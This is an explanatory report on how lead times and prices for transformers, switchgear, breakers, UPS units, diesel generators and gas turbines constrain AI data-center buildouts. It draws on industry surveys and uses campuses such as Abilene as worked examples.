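# Shortages of transformers, switchgear and gas turbines as a limit on the AI buildout

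## The electrical equipment between a power plant and an AI chip

AI data centers are buildings filled with specialized computer chips, and the biggest campuses now draw about a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. That electricity passes through heavy equipment between the power plant and the chips. Transformers raise and lower the voltage, switchgear connects circuits and cuts off faults, and batteries and generators supply power when the main supply fails. Since 2024, buyers have reported waits of two to seven years for the largest of these items. Demand is also rising quickly. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centers worldwide will use 946 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 416 in 2024.

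A campus can take its power from the grid, from a plant on its own site, or from temporary generators that run until a grid connection is ready. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) groups the equipment by these three options and calls the temporary kind "bridge power". All three require transformers and switchgear. On-site and bridge power also require generators, often gas turbines.

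### From the generator to the rack

A gas turbine spins a generator, which produces alternating current (AC). *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models plants that generate at 13 to 19 kilovolts (kV). A generator step-up transformer then raises the voltage for the transmission line. US transmission lines operate at 115 to 765 kV, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014).

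High voltage reduces the heat lost in the wires. Power is the product of voltage and current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat loss grows with the square of the current. Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For most loads the MVA figure is slightly higher than the figure in megawatts, because some of the current in an AC circuit moves back and forth without doing useful work but still heats the conductors. A three-phase line carrying 1,000 MVA needs about 1,700 amperes at 345 kV, ten times as much at 34.5 kV, and 1.2 million amperes at the 480 volts of a US data hall. The voltage therefore stays high until the power is close to the machines that use it.

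At the edge of the campus, a substation transformer lowers the voltage, typically to about 34.5 kV, for distribution between buildings. High-voltage circuit breakers protect this transformer on the grid side, and medium-voltage switchgear divides its output among many feeders. Each feeder supplies distribution transformers next to the buildings. US law defines distribution transformers as having an input of 34.5 kV or less and an output of 600 volts or less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026), and the Department of Energy adds a 5 MVA limit. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory review by Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026), gives the usual output as 480 volts in the United States and 400 volts in Europe and Asia. The chip designer NVIDIA describes a variant that converts 35 kV to 415 volts.

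Low-voltage switchboards pass the power to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over within milliseconds if the incoming power dips or fails. The batteries need to last only until backup generators start. The California Energy Commission's *Walsh Data Center*, which describes an 80 MW project in the state, says the UPS also lets the computers ride through brief disturbances without starting the generators.

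Power distribution units and overhead conductors called busways carry current from the UPS to the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current (DC) at 48 volts, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage to less than one volt. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites industry reports of AI racks that draw near or above 100 kilowatts. At 48 volts, a 100-kilowatt rack carries more than 2,000 amperes, which is one reason some new designs raise the voltage and remove steps from the chain.

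An on-site gas plant shortens the path. In the layout that Newkirk and colleagues modeled, one set of transformers raises the generator voltage to 34.5 kV for the campus and another lowers it to 480 volts, with no transmission line between them.

### How a transformer works

A transformer consists of two coils of wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first coil, the primary winding, magnetizes the core first in one direction and then in the other, 60 times a second in the United States. The changing magnetism induces a voltage in every turn of the second coil. Since the voltage per turn is the same in both coils, the ratio of turns sets the ratio of voltages:

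V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂

Here V is the voltage and N the number of turns. Ignoring how the three phases connect, a 345 kV to 34.5 kV transformer has ten turns on the high-voltage side for each turn on the low-voltage side. Current changes in the opposite ratio, so power in equals power out, less a loss usually under one percent in large units. A transformer cannot work with steady direct current because it produces no changing magnetic field.

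The core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Steelmakers roll this steel so that its crystals line up and magnetize easily along one direction. A coating on each sheet blocks stray currents that would heat the core. The windings in a power transformer are copper with paper-based insulation. The core and windings sit in a steel tank, normally filled with oil that insulates them and carries away heat. The conductors pass out through the tank wall inside insulating porcelain or polymer sleeves called bushings.

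Moisture and dust weaken a transformer's insulation, so much of the factory work is designed to keep them out. The U.S. Department of Energy lists the manufacturing steps as design, core building, winding, drying, tank production, final assembly and testing. The tank has to be ready before the core and windings leave the drying oven, because they start absorbing moisture again once they are out. The work requires heavy cranes, large drying and test equipment, and skilled winders. A missing bushing can delay an otherwise complete unit.

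Large transformers are also close to one-off products. Makers build about 1.3 units per design, according to the department's 2014 study, and its research agency ARPA-E (2026) was still using that figure in January 2026. In the department's examples, a 300 MVA unit weighs 170 to 225 tons, and the heaviest transformer listed weighs 410 tons. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that 1.5 million distribution transformers were shipped in the United States in 2021, most of them far smaller than the units a data center uses. A factory that mass-produces small transformers lacks the cranes and test bays for a 300 MVA unit, so the transformer shortage covers several markets that can tighten or ease separately.

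### How a gas turbine works

A gas turbine is a jet engine that turns a shaft. At the front, a compressor with many rows of blades squeezes incoming air to about 20 times atmospheric pressure. The air then enters a combustor, where burning natural gas heats it to around 1,500 °C in the most advanced machines. The hot gas expands through more rows of blades at the back and spins them. Roughly half the power from these blades runs the compressor, and the rest turns the generator.

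The blades nearest the combustor are the hardest part of a gas turbine to make. The gas around them is hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy. A ceramic coating and cool air flowing through internal passages keep them from melting. Makers cast the most demanding ones as single crystals, a process few foundries have mastered.

A simple-cycle plant releases its exhaust at 500 to 600 °C and turns about 35 to 43 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This raises efficiency to about 60 percent, but the plant also needs a boiler, a steam turbine and a condenser, and it takes longer to build.

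Utilities mostly use heavy-duty turbines for large combined-cycle plants, and the largest single turbines exceed 400 MW. Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from aircraft engines, produce tens of megawatts, start within minutes and arrive largely preassembled. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe developed for OpenAI and Oracle, has a 360.5 MW simple-cycle plant, according to the computing specialist Lockwood. The data firm Cleanview identifies the plant's turbines as GE Vernova aeroderivatives and Solar Turbines Titan 350s, which are industrial turbines of similar size. According to Crusoe's *An Inside Look at the Abilene AI Data Center*, the plant will eventually provide backup power in place of diesel generators.

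### What a 1 GW campus needs

An example campus draws 1,000 MW at its peak, with about 830 MW going to the computers and the rest to cooling and losses. Abilene is close to this size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) counts eight buildings with about 103 MW of computing load each, or 824 MW in all. Newkirk and colleagues allow 131 MW for 100,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, and at that rate the example campus would hold about 760,000 of them. With a typical power factor (the ratio of megawatts to megavolt-amperes) of 0.95, its 1,000 MW peak load is 1,053 MVA.

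Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the builder's own account, describes a main substation that can serve as a model. It is a 1 GW, 345 kV substation with five main transformers and a layout that includes an in-service spare. A rating of 300 MVA per transformer is a reasonable assumption, close to the 295 MVA units in Mortenson's *Highlander 500kV Solar Substation*. At that rating, four transformers can carry the whole load, and the fifth covers a failure. If two transmission lines feed the five transformers, a common layout with three breakers for every two circuits needs 11 high-voltage breakers.

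Counts for the next layer come from a data center in Temple, Texas, with a potential load of 185 MW. Burns & McDonnell's *Power Play* (2023) reports 18 lineups of switchgear, 100 transformers and 100 switchboards there, which scales to about 100 lineups and 540 transformers at 1 GW. If designers instead install four power trains for every three that the load requires, 1,053 MVA becomes about 1,400 MVA, or 560 transformers of 2.5 MVA, which is close to the scaled count. The Temple project cost a little over $100 million, or less than $1 million per megawatt, compared with the $10 million to $11 million per megawatt that Song and colleagues give for Dallas, so it probably had much less backup equipment than an AI campus. The UPS count in the table comes from the four-for-three rule, and the diesel count comes from the Californian project, which planned 33 generators for 80 MW.

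| Equipment | Approximate number | Rating of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 2 gas turbines, 1 steam turbine | 330 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Generator step-up transformers | 3 | 400 MVA | 1,200 MVA |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 11 | 345 kV | |
| Substation transformers | 5, including a spare | 300 MVA | 1,500 MVA |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 100 lineups | 34.5 kV | |
| Distribution transformers | 560 | 2.5 MVA | 1,400 MVA |
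| UPS units | 740 | 1.5 MW | 1,110 MW |
| Backup diesel generators | 410 | 2.5–3 MW | 1,000–1,200 MW |

The three layers of transformers add up to 4,100 MVA, or about four megavolt-amperes for each megawatt of load. The total is this high because the same power passes through every layer and each layer has its own margin and spares. Without the margin and spares, the ratio would still be a little over three. Another voltage change between the plant and the campus adds a layer, as do small transformers inside the power distribution units. An on-site plant that feeds the campus directly at 34.5 kV avoids the substation layer, which reduces the total to about 2,600 MVA, but it needs spare generators because it has no grid as backup. With turbines of about 36 MW, the average at Abilene, supplying the load would take 28 turbines before any spares.

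*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) estimates that conventional transformers take 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (GVA, or 1,000 MVA), while data-center transformers take 446 tons of steel and 280 tons of copper. At those rates, the transformers alone for the campus and its plant need about 3,400 tons of steel, only part of it grain-oriented, and 570 tons of copper.

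### Orders, slots and backlogs

Manufacturers build large transformers to order. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the buyer first prequalifies manufacturers by auditing their factories and quality control, which can take several years for a new supplier. The buyer then sends specifications to the qualified manufacturers, each of them prepares a design and a price, and the buyer places a firm order with the winner.

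The buyer normally pays a deposit with the order and makes further payments as the work advances. The manufacturer assigns the unit a factory slot, which is the period when it will use the winding shop, drying oven and test bay. Lead time is the time from firm order to delivery. A quoted lead time is the seller's estimate on the day of the quote, and the actual time can be longer or shorter.

When lead times are long, customers spend most of the wait in a queue behind earlier orders. A manufacturer's backlog is the firm orders it has accepted but not yet delivered. If a factory finishes 50 units a year and has a backlog of 150, a new customer waits about three years, even if building the unit takes only a few months. The wait can grow while output is rising if orders rise faster, and it can shrink without any new factories once orders slow.

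Turbine makers also sell slot reservations, which hold a developer's place in future production before it signs a firm order. Developers often reserve slots before they have permits or financing for the plant, and they usually forfeit some or all of the fee if they withdraw. Backlog in the strict sense excludes these reservations, so it understates how full a turbine factory is. Adding them to firm orders overstates certain sales, because developers can still withdraw.

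### How one late item holds up a building

Power has to pass through every stage of the chain, so the building can't run until the last item arrives. If a project depends on seven kinds of equipment, each with an independent 90 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all seven are on time is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. A missing distribution transformer idles about 2 MW of load, whereas a missing substation transformer can idle close to 300 MW.

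According to Song and colleagues, a data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid-side work takes 5 to 10 years, and in some cases a finished building could not connect. Equipment accounts for only some of that gap, and studies, permits and new lines also contribute. In *Short circuit*, Bazilian and Baker (2026) describe two new data centers in Silicon Valley that stood complete but idle, which they attribute to missing power equipment.

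At Abilene, three of the five permanent transformers for the large substation were not available in time, so Mortenson had to install temporary units and replace them later. The first transformer went live in December 2025 and the whole substation in March 2026, with the three permanent replacements due by October. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings began operating in May 2026 and the last two around the start of November. These dates are based partly on satellite images, and nothing in them suggests that the late transformers delayed the buildings.

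Developers have good reason to pay for such workarounds. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of each Abilene building, including chips, at about $3.9 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $65 million for each month a building sits idle, unless its chips can be used elsewhere. The Department of Energy listed a price of $4 million for a 500 MVA, 345 kV transformer in 2011, and even several times that would be small compared with the cost of a month's delay.

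A shortage can therefore have four effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can delay a project, as in the Silicon Valley case. It can raise the cost of a project that still opens on time, as at Abilene. It can change who gets the equipment, if an AI developer outbids a utility and a housing estate or factory has to wait instead. Or it can reduce the total amount of data-center power that developers build by 2030.

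A one-time delay is easy to confuse with a cap on annual additions if capacity is measured only up to a fixed date. Suppose developers could add 10 GW a year. A single six-month delay would leave them 5 GW short at the end of 2030, and the shortfall would stay at 5 GW. If equipment shortages instead limited them to 8 GW a year from 2027 through 2030, they would end 8 GW short, and the shortfall would grow by 2 GW a year until factories expanded or designs changed.

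## Surveys of waiting times and prices for large transformers

The most widely quoted figures on the transformer shortage come from Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy that tracks US equipment lead times every quarter. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported average waits of 128 weeks (roughly 29 months) for power transformers and about 144 weeks (roughly 33 months) for generator step-up transformers. According to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, Wood Mackenzie also found that prices had risen 77 percent for power transformers and 45 percent for step-up units since 2019. It estimated that US supply in 2025 would fall short of demand by 30 percent for power transformers and 10 percent for distribution transformers.

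*Making the connection* (2025), which Wood Mackenzie produced with the trade group American Clean Power, reports that the average wait fell from one quarter to the next for large units, from 138 weeks to 128 for power transformers and from 148 to 143 for step-up units. The average for three-phase pad-mount transformers, which a large campus needs by the hundred, rose from 30 weeks to 46. A developer who takes 18 months to put up a building can still order pad-mount transformers when construction starts, but has to order a power transformer with a 128-week wait almost a year earlier.

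### From 2019 to 2026

According to the trade journal Power Magazine, waits for transformers ranged from 30 to 60 weeks before the pandemic, depending on the unit's size and whether the buyer regularly reordered a proven design. By the last quarter of 2023, the average wait for large power transformers and step-up units was 120 to 130 weeks.

Wood Mackenzie analysts published two different average waiting times in 2024. Chopra and Boucher, in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, reported that the average rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. Schwartz, in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, put the average for power and step-up transformers at about 150 weeks, three times the 2021 level. The two averages are 30 weeks apart, so the ten-week improvement in 2025 could easily be noise. The 2025 figures still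 suggest waits had stopped growing.

Wood Mackenzie's public statements in 2026 give ranges, which are hard to compare with the earlier averages. Its analyst Ben Boucher told Channel Dive in May that waits for large power transformers had reached up to three years. The consultancy's 2026 report on data-center equipment gives 18 to 36 months for critical components, according to the American Public Power Association. In late August, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) presented the 2025 averages of 128 and 144 weeks as current, more than a year after the survey.

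Other sources from 2026 mostly give higher figures. In May, pv magazine reported that PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. The chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, told S&P Global in January that his company's large units took up to 40 months. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites a July review by the bank CoBank, which found waits of three or four years for some utility equipment. Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada's Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) gives the most recent figure, two to four years for large power transformers. The exception is the consultancy Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), which gives waits of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.

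The main worldwide comparison comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which surveyed leading companies in the industry in 2024 for *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). It found that buyers needed up to four years to secure a large power transformer. Average waits were 1.8 times as long in 2023–24 as in 2021–22. That is a smaller increase than Wood Mackenzie found in the United States, partly because waits had already begun to lengthen in 2021–22.

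| Source | Date of figure | Wait in months | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie | Second quarter of 2025 | 29 | US average, power transformers |
| Wood Mackenzie | Second quarter of 2025 | 33 | US average, step-up transformers |
| IEA | 2024 | Up to 48 | Large power transformers worldwide |
| S&P Global | January 2026 | Up to 40 | Hitachi Energy's large transformers |
| Rystad Energy | May 2026 | Over 12; over 24 | Most power transformers; the largest |
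| pv magazine | May 2026 | Up to 48 | PwC analysts on high-capacity units |
| Foley & Lardner | July 2026 | 36–48 in some cases | CoBank on utility equipment |
| Electrifying Canada | October 2026 | 24–48 | Large power transformers |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement over waiting times arises because some figures are averages and others are the longest waits. Wood Mackenzie has given both. Its survey found an average wait of 128 weeks, or about 29 months. Shortly afterwards, in August 2025, it estimated that waits had doubled or tripled since 2019 to as long as four years, according to *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025).

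Lead times also depend on size and voltage. Wood Mackenzie groups them by transformer type but not by voltage, so one average can include both a small substation unit and a much larger 345 kV one. That average can change just because buyers ordered a different mix. A Hitachi Energy representative told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units took three to six years, with specialized designs at the top of the range. The main transformers of a gigawatt campus are transmission-scale, so they probably take longer than the 128-week average.

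Sellers and buyers also measure waiting times from different starting points. Wood Mackenzie counts weeks from receipt of the order. The IEA's outline of a purchase includes procurement and technical specification phases before manufacturing begins, so "up to four years to secure" a transformer may include months before an order is placed. Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed by Power Magazine, denied that there was a shortage and offered delivery of standard substation units 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the engineering drawings. Tarver has a commercial interest in saying so, and the magazine could not verify his claim, but it is close to Rystad's figure for ordinary units. He says utilities' approved-vendor lists keep such offers from reaching the people who could accept them. Auditing a new supplier can take years, so a utility may be unable to buy from one that offers faster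 delivery.

Buyers who meet regularly with manufacturers have coped better with the shortage, according to Schwartz. They commit to rough quantities years in advance and settle the details of each unit 16 weeks before production. Hitachi Energy has an eight-year agreement with Sweden's grid operator for deliveries from 2027 to 2032, the IEA reports. When such a customer specifies a transformer, the remaining wait may look short because the customer made the commitment years earlier. A data-center developer with no earlier commitment gets whatever production slots remain.

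Most of these figures are also estimates of future deliveries. A transformer ordered in May 2025 with a 128-week wait would arrive in late October 2027, so nobody can check the estimate yet. A transformer that arrived in May 2025 after the same wait was ordered in December 2022. Surveys of quotes and of completed deliveries would therefore describe markets more than two years apart, and Wood Mackenzie's summary does not separate the two.

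Utilities and public bodies confirm that waits lengthened, but not all of their figures are independent measurements. Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington State, confirmed longer waits for some equipment to Utility Dive. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, gave a range of two to four years. NIAC took its supporting averages from Wood Mackenzie, but added that one US factory was quoting five years. The Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* attributes figures of 120 and 210 weeks to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. These are probably the same data that Chopra and Boucher used, since they had already published the same two numbers.

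### Reading the supply deficit

Wood Mackenzie defines the supply deficit as the amount by which annual demand exceeds available supply, taking the order backlog into account. It published a deficit of 30 percent for power transformers in August 2025, and its September chart shows 39 percent. The two figures may describe nearly the same gap, because if demand is 39 percent above supply, supply is 28 percent below demand. For step-up units, the chart shows a deficit of 100 percent, meaning demand is twice supply, and a shortfall of just over 700 units.

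Orders that exceed a year's production join the queue, so a 30 percent deficit does not mean that 30 percent of projects went without a transformer. If makers received 39 percent more orders than they could build, and output stayed constant, the queue would grow by about 20 weeks in a year. Yet the average wait for power transformers fell by ten weeks between the first and second quarters of 2025. One quarter's change is not enough to refute an annual estimate, and counting the backlog complicates the comparison. Still, the waiting times are closer to direct observation than the deficit, which depends on a model of demand and supply.

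### Prices

Estimates of the price increase agree fairly well. Wood Mackenzie's figure of 77 percent since 2019 is close to the IEA's of around 75 percent, but the IEA's is adjusted for inflation, so the nominal increase was larger. Some orders cost 2.6 times their pre-pandemic level. Electrifying Canada reports a rise of more than 50 percent since 2020. Boucher's figures from May 2026, which have no stated starting year, are 50 percent for large transformers and more than 100 percent for distribution units.

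Much of the increase came before 2023. Wood Mackenzie's price index for power transformers rose 15 percent between January 2023 and March 2025. If the total increase since 2019 was 77 percent, prices were about 54 percent above their 2019 level by January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Material costs explain part of the rise in transformer prices. The price of grain-oriented electrical steel doubled after January 2020 and copper rose by about half, according to Chopra and Boucher. Transformer prices kept rising after material costs eased because suppliers raised their margins. Schwartz estimates that margins on power transformers quadrupled after 2020, while prices rose 70 to 75 percent, and that margins now make up about a fifth of the price buyers pay. By those figures, higher margins account for 35 to 40 percent of the price increase.

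Higher transformer prices do little to discourage data-center orders, because a month's delay costs an AI developer far more.

### What drove demand

Much of the growth in demand came from new power plants, particularly renewable ones. Wood Mackenzie estimates that US demand for step-up transformers grew 274 percent between 2019 and 2025. The firm attributes this growth mainly to wind and solar projects, each of which needs a step-up transformer to connect to the transmission grid, although articles about AI often quote the figure. Annual solar installations rose by more than 400 percent over the same period.

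Wood Mackenzie's chart shows demand growth of 116 percent for power transformers as a group and 91 percent for substation transformers. Press reports commonly give the 116 percent figure for substation transformers by mistake. Demand for three-phase pad-mounts grew 69 percent.

Electrification and new industry also increased demand for transformers. US electricity demand rose about 7 percent from 2019 to 2024, after a slight decline over the previous decade, as people bought electric vehicles and heat pumps and companies built factories and data centers. Spending on factory construction rose 96 percent in three years. Utilities also buy equipment to replace what storms destroy and to strengthen their networks.

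How much old age contributes is harder to establish. About 55 percent of US distribution transformers are more than 33 years old, according to a Department of Energy study cited by Wood Mackenzie. Reports often put the average age of large power transformers at about 40 years. ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traces that figure to industry participants' estimates, unsupported by unit-by-unit data, in a 2011 trade dispute over Korean imports. Even a reliable average would not show how many transformers utilities replace each year, because many outlast their design life.

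Supply was struggling at the same time. During the pandemic, steel and copper producers cut output, expecting demand to fall, and transformer factories had trouble finding skilled workers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that federal policy also helped create the shortage. In line with this view, Schwartz describes a proposed efficiency rule that would have pushed nearly 95 percent of distribution transformers onto a different core steel, which factories could not make on their existing lines. The final rule of April 2024 let about 75 percent of the market keep the usual steel.

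The shortage was well under way before AI developers became important customers. Waits for transformers, especially distribution units, grew from three to six months in 2019 to 12 to 30 months in 2023, according to the Department of Energy. E&E News' *Transformer shortage hits utilities in storm season* reports that early in the shortage, utilities waited 18 months to almost two years and some manufacturers cancelled orders they could not fill. Data centers bought less than 2 percent of US electrical equipment around 2020, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate in Channel Dive.

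Data centers now contribute much more to the shortage. Wood Mackenzie expects them to account for 68 percent of the growth in US electricity demand from 2026 to 2030. It also expects cuts in clean-energy tax credits to reduce demand for step-up transformers. Manufacturers could then shift some factory time from solar and wind developers to gas plants and substations for data centers, so AI demand could grow faster than transformer output for a while without lengthening the queue.

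### Early and duplicate orders

Long waits change how buyers order. According to pv magazine, an engineer at Burns & McDonnell told Reuters Events that some developers pay a premium for production slots before they have settled on a site. Global Data Center Hub describes developers who order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. A buyer worried about delays can also place the same order with two manufacturers and cancel the slower one, which makes demand look higher than it is.

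Early ordering can lengthen a queue even when every order is genuine. Suppose projects need 100 transformers a year, factories build 100 a year, and buyers order one year ahead. The backlog is 100 units and the wait is one year. If buyers switch to ordering three years ahead, they place 200 additional orders. The backlog grows to 300 and a new customer must wait three years, even though factories still deliver the 100 transformers that projects need each year.

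Duplicate orders make the quoted wait longer than the real one. If buyers later cancel 60 of those 300 orders, the last customer in line waits 2.4 years instead of three. Manufacturers can't easily tell which orders buyers will cancel, which is one reason they hesitate to expand. *Electrical transformers could be a giant bottleneck waiting for the AI industry* (Sloan, 2024) compares them to chipmakers a few years earlier, who invested to meet a shortage before demand dried up.

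Something similar has already happened with small pole-mounted transformers. Utilities stockpiled them through 2022 and 2023, and by 2024 orders had fallen and waits had begun to ease, according to Schwartz. Duplication is probably less common among large power transformers, because each has its own design and the buyer pays a deposit. Slot reservations and standard pad-mounts are easier to duplicate or resell. The evidence is anecdotal, so the share of speculative orders is unknown. Duplicates alone probably don't explain the whole shortage, because buyers would normally cancel them once the first unit arrived, and waits of three to four years have persisted since 2024.

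### From a long wait to a delayed project

A long wait delays a project only if the transformer arrives after everything else is ready. The IEA found that permitting was still the main cause of delay for transmission projects, ahead of equipment. An extra-high-voltage line takes an average of eight years to develop in Europe and the United States, so a grid company can order a transformer halfway through, wait four years and still have it on time. A data center developer has less time to wait, since construction usually takes 18 to 36 months, but may still open on schedule by reserving a slot early, buying a unit from another project or installing a temporary one, as Mortenson did at Abilene.

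To count delays caused by transformers, a researcher would need to know when each project needed its transformer, when the transformer arrived, and the state of the permits, grid connection and building on that day. Surveys of average waits collect none of this. Chopra and Boucher came closest to an estimate when they wrote that up to 25 percent of renewable projects worldwide could be at risk of delay because of transformers. Their figure was a prediction about solar and wind farms, based on conversations with developers and suppliers.

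## Surveys of switchgear, UPS systems and backup generators for data centers

A developer who has secured a power transformer still has to buy the breakers that protect it and hundreds of smaller pieces of equipment for the site. In 2026, switchgear and UPS systems for data centers in the Americas typically take seven to nine months to arrive, large diesel generators about two years, and high-voltage circuit breakers two to three years.

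### High-voltage circuit breakers

When a fault occurs on a 345 kV line, the breaker has to interrupt tens of thousands of amperes within a fraction of a second. Its contacts separate, but current keeps flowing through an arc of hot gas between them. Most breakers at this voltage blow an insulating gas across the arc, which goes out as the alternating current passes through zero. Few companies make these breakers. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova are among those that do. Production requires gas-tight tanks, large bushings and high-voltage test halls, so it faces some of the same bottlenecks as production of large transformers.

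Boucher's *The challenge of growing electricity demand in the US* put the average US wait at 151 weeks in the last quarter of 2023, up more than 130 percent in a year. The Cobb County Courier describes 151 weeks as roughly double the pre-pandemic norm, which would be about 75 weeks. These comparisons are hard to reconcile, because a 130 percent rise implies an average of about 65 weeks in late 2022, less than the pre-pandemic norm, although waits for other grid equipment had already lengthened by then. A few unusual quotes can move the average for such a specialized product, so the 2023 peak may be overstated.

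Waits have not fallen much since. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, an account of Rystad Energy's May 2026 report, puts them at two to three years in Europe and North America, about twice the 2019 level. Wood Mackenzie estimated that US demand for high-voltage breakers exceeded supply by 20 percent in 2025, about half the gap for power transformers.

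### Medium- and low-voltage switchgear

Switchgear consists of rows of steel cabinets that hold breakers, copper bars, sensors and protective relays. The parts are mostly standard, but each building needs its own arrangement. Engineers calculate the fault current at each point and choose settings so that only the breaker nearest a fault opens. The manufacturer then prepares drawings, waits for the customer to approve them, builds and wires the cabinets, and tests them. Changes to the building can require revised drawings, so a director at the supplier Prism Power Group advises buyers to freeze their designs early (Alsop, 2026, *Switch to a strategic procurement approach when it comes to switchgear*).

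Developing a new product takes even longer. According to the manufacturer ABB, its customer Hanley Energy took 11 months to develop a full range of low-voltage switchgear, rated up to 5,000 amperes and meeting both US and international standards, for a client that had allowed 12 months.

Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for US switchgear at 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, down from 47 in the first. More recent averages are lower. *Supply chain* (2026), a review of data-center equipment by the construction consultancy Linesight, gives waits of just over 30 weeks to 40 weeks for low- and medium-voltage switchgear in the Americas. Rystad gives 24 to 32 weeks for standard medium-voltage systems.

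Other sources describe much longer waits. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says medium-voltage switchgear in North America can take 80 weeks. Giga Energy, which sells electrical equipment, cites contractors' reports from early 2026 of waits of about 52 weeks for standard switchboards, more than 84 weeks for heavier ones, and two to three years for medium-voltage gear built to data-center specifications. In July, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reported that some suppliers had effectively sold their switchgear output through 2028. *Data center power equipment planning beyond lead time* (2026), from Maverick Power, another seller, says lead times are stabilizing across much of the industry.

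Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between typical and difficult orders. Linesight's range is the best guide to typical orders because it covers data-center projects specifically. A new customer with an unusual design should expect a wait closer to Giga Energy's figures.

None of these sources gives waiting times for 2019. Linesight, whose series starts in 2024, reports only that waits remain above earlier norms. Price data go back further. Wood Mackenzie found that medium-voltage switchgear prices rose 50 percent between January 2021 and March 2025, close to Rystad's estimate of 45 to 50 percent since 2020.

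### UPS systems

The usual UPS for a large data center converts incoming AC to DC, keeps a battery charged from the DC side, and converts the power back to AC for the computers. Each unit needs power semiconductors, capacitors and control boards, and makers of electric vehicles and solar inverters buy many of the same parts. Manufacturers also have to test the electronics under load. According to McKinsey, data-center designs now change at least once a year, which leaves suppliers less time to redesign and requalify their equipment.

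Linesight puts lead times for UPS systems in the same range as those for switchgear, from just over 30 weeks to 40, with modest improvement in 2026, but gives no earlier peak for them. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, instead measures the share of operators with supply problems. In its *Data Center Supply Chain Survey Results* (2026), 62 percent of respondents reported delays over the previous 18 months, down nine percentage points from a year earlier. UPS systems were the most affected equipment, at 35 percent. Uptime's *Supply chains show signs of stability, but delays persist* (2025), based on the same autumn 2025 survey, reports the fewest disruptions in five years but growing strain on UPS supply.

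The improvement may not have lasted. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed operators in April and May, found that the share of management teams "very concerned" about supply disruption had risen eight percentage points. Few of these operators run AI campuses. Three-quarters had no rack drawing 30 kilowatts or more, so the surveys mostly describe the ordinary data centers that compete with AI developers for the same equipment.

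### Backup generators

A typical large backup generator produces 2.5 to 3 MW from a diesel engine with 16 or 20 cylinders. The engine block is an iron casting that weighs several tons, and few foundries and machine shops can handle one that size. The crankshaft also needs a large forging. Mining trucks, ships and oilfield pumps use engines of the same class, so data centers compete with those industries for supply.

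Waits for backup generators have grown while waits for switchgear have eased. Linesight reports generator waits of 60 to 70 weeks in 2024 and 100 to 105 weeks from 2025 into 2026. Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues give nearly the same upper limit, 107 weeks, for Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce. They wrote for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated fund had bet on the shares of Generac, a rival of those manufacturers, but Linesight's figure supports theirs.

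The shortage mainly affects large engines. Global Power Supply's *Generator Lead Times in 2026* (2026), a dealer's guide, lists lead times of 12 to 26 weeks for diesel sets of up to 400 kilowatts. A data center could use many small generators instead, but a 100-megawatt site would need 250 of the 400-kilowatt sets, each with its own controls, fuel supply and maintenance.

Generac recently entered the market for large generator sets. In Data Center Frontier's *Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy*, a company representative says it delivers sets without enclosures in 30 to 35 weeks and packaged units in under 50, about a third of the wait at established manufacturers. The claim comes from the seller, but it is plausible because a new entrant has a short queue. The wait will lengthen if many developers order from Generac. A single campus can take a large share of any factory's output. Industrial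 Info Resources reports that Amazon applied for permits for 588 permanent backup generators at one site in North Carolina.

| Equipment | Wait before 2020 | Highest reported average or typical wait | Wait in 2026 | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage breakers | About 52–78 weeks, implied | 151 weeks, late 2023 | 104–156 weeks | Boucher; Power Peak Digest |
| Medium- and low-voltage switchgear | No figure | 47 weeks, early 2025 | Low 30s to 40 weeks | Wood Mackenzie; Linesight |
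| UPS systems | No figure | No figure | Low 30s to 40 weeks | Linesight |
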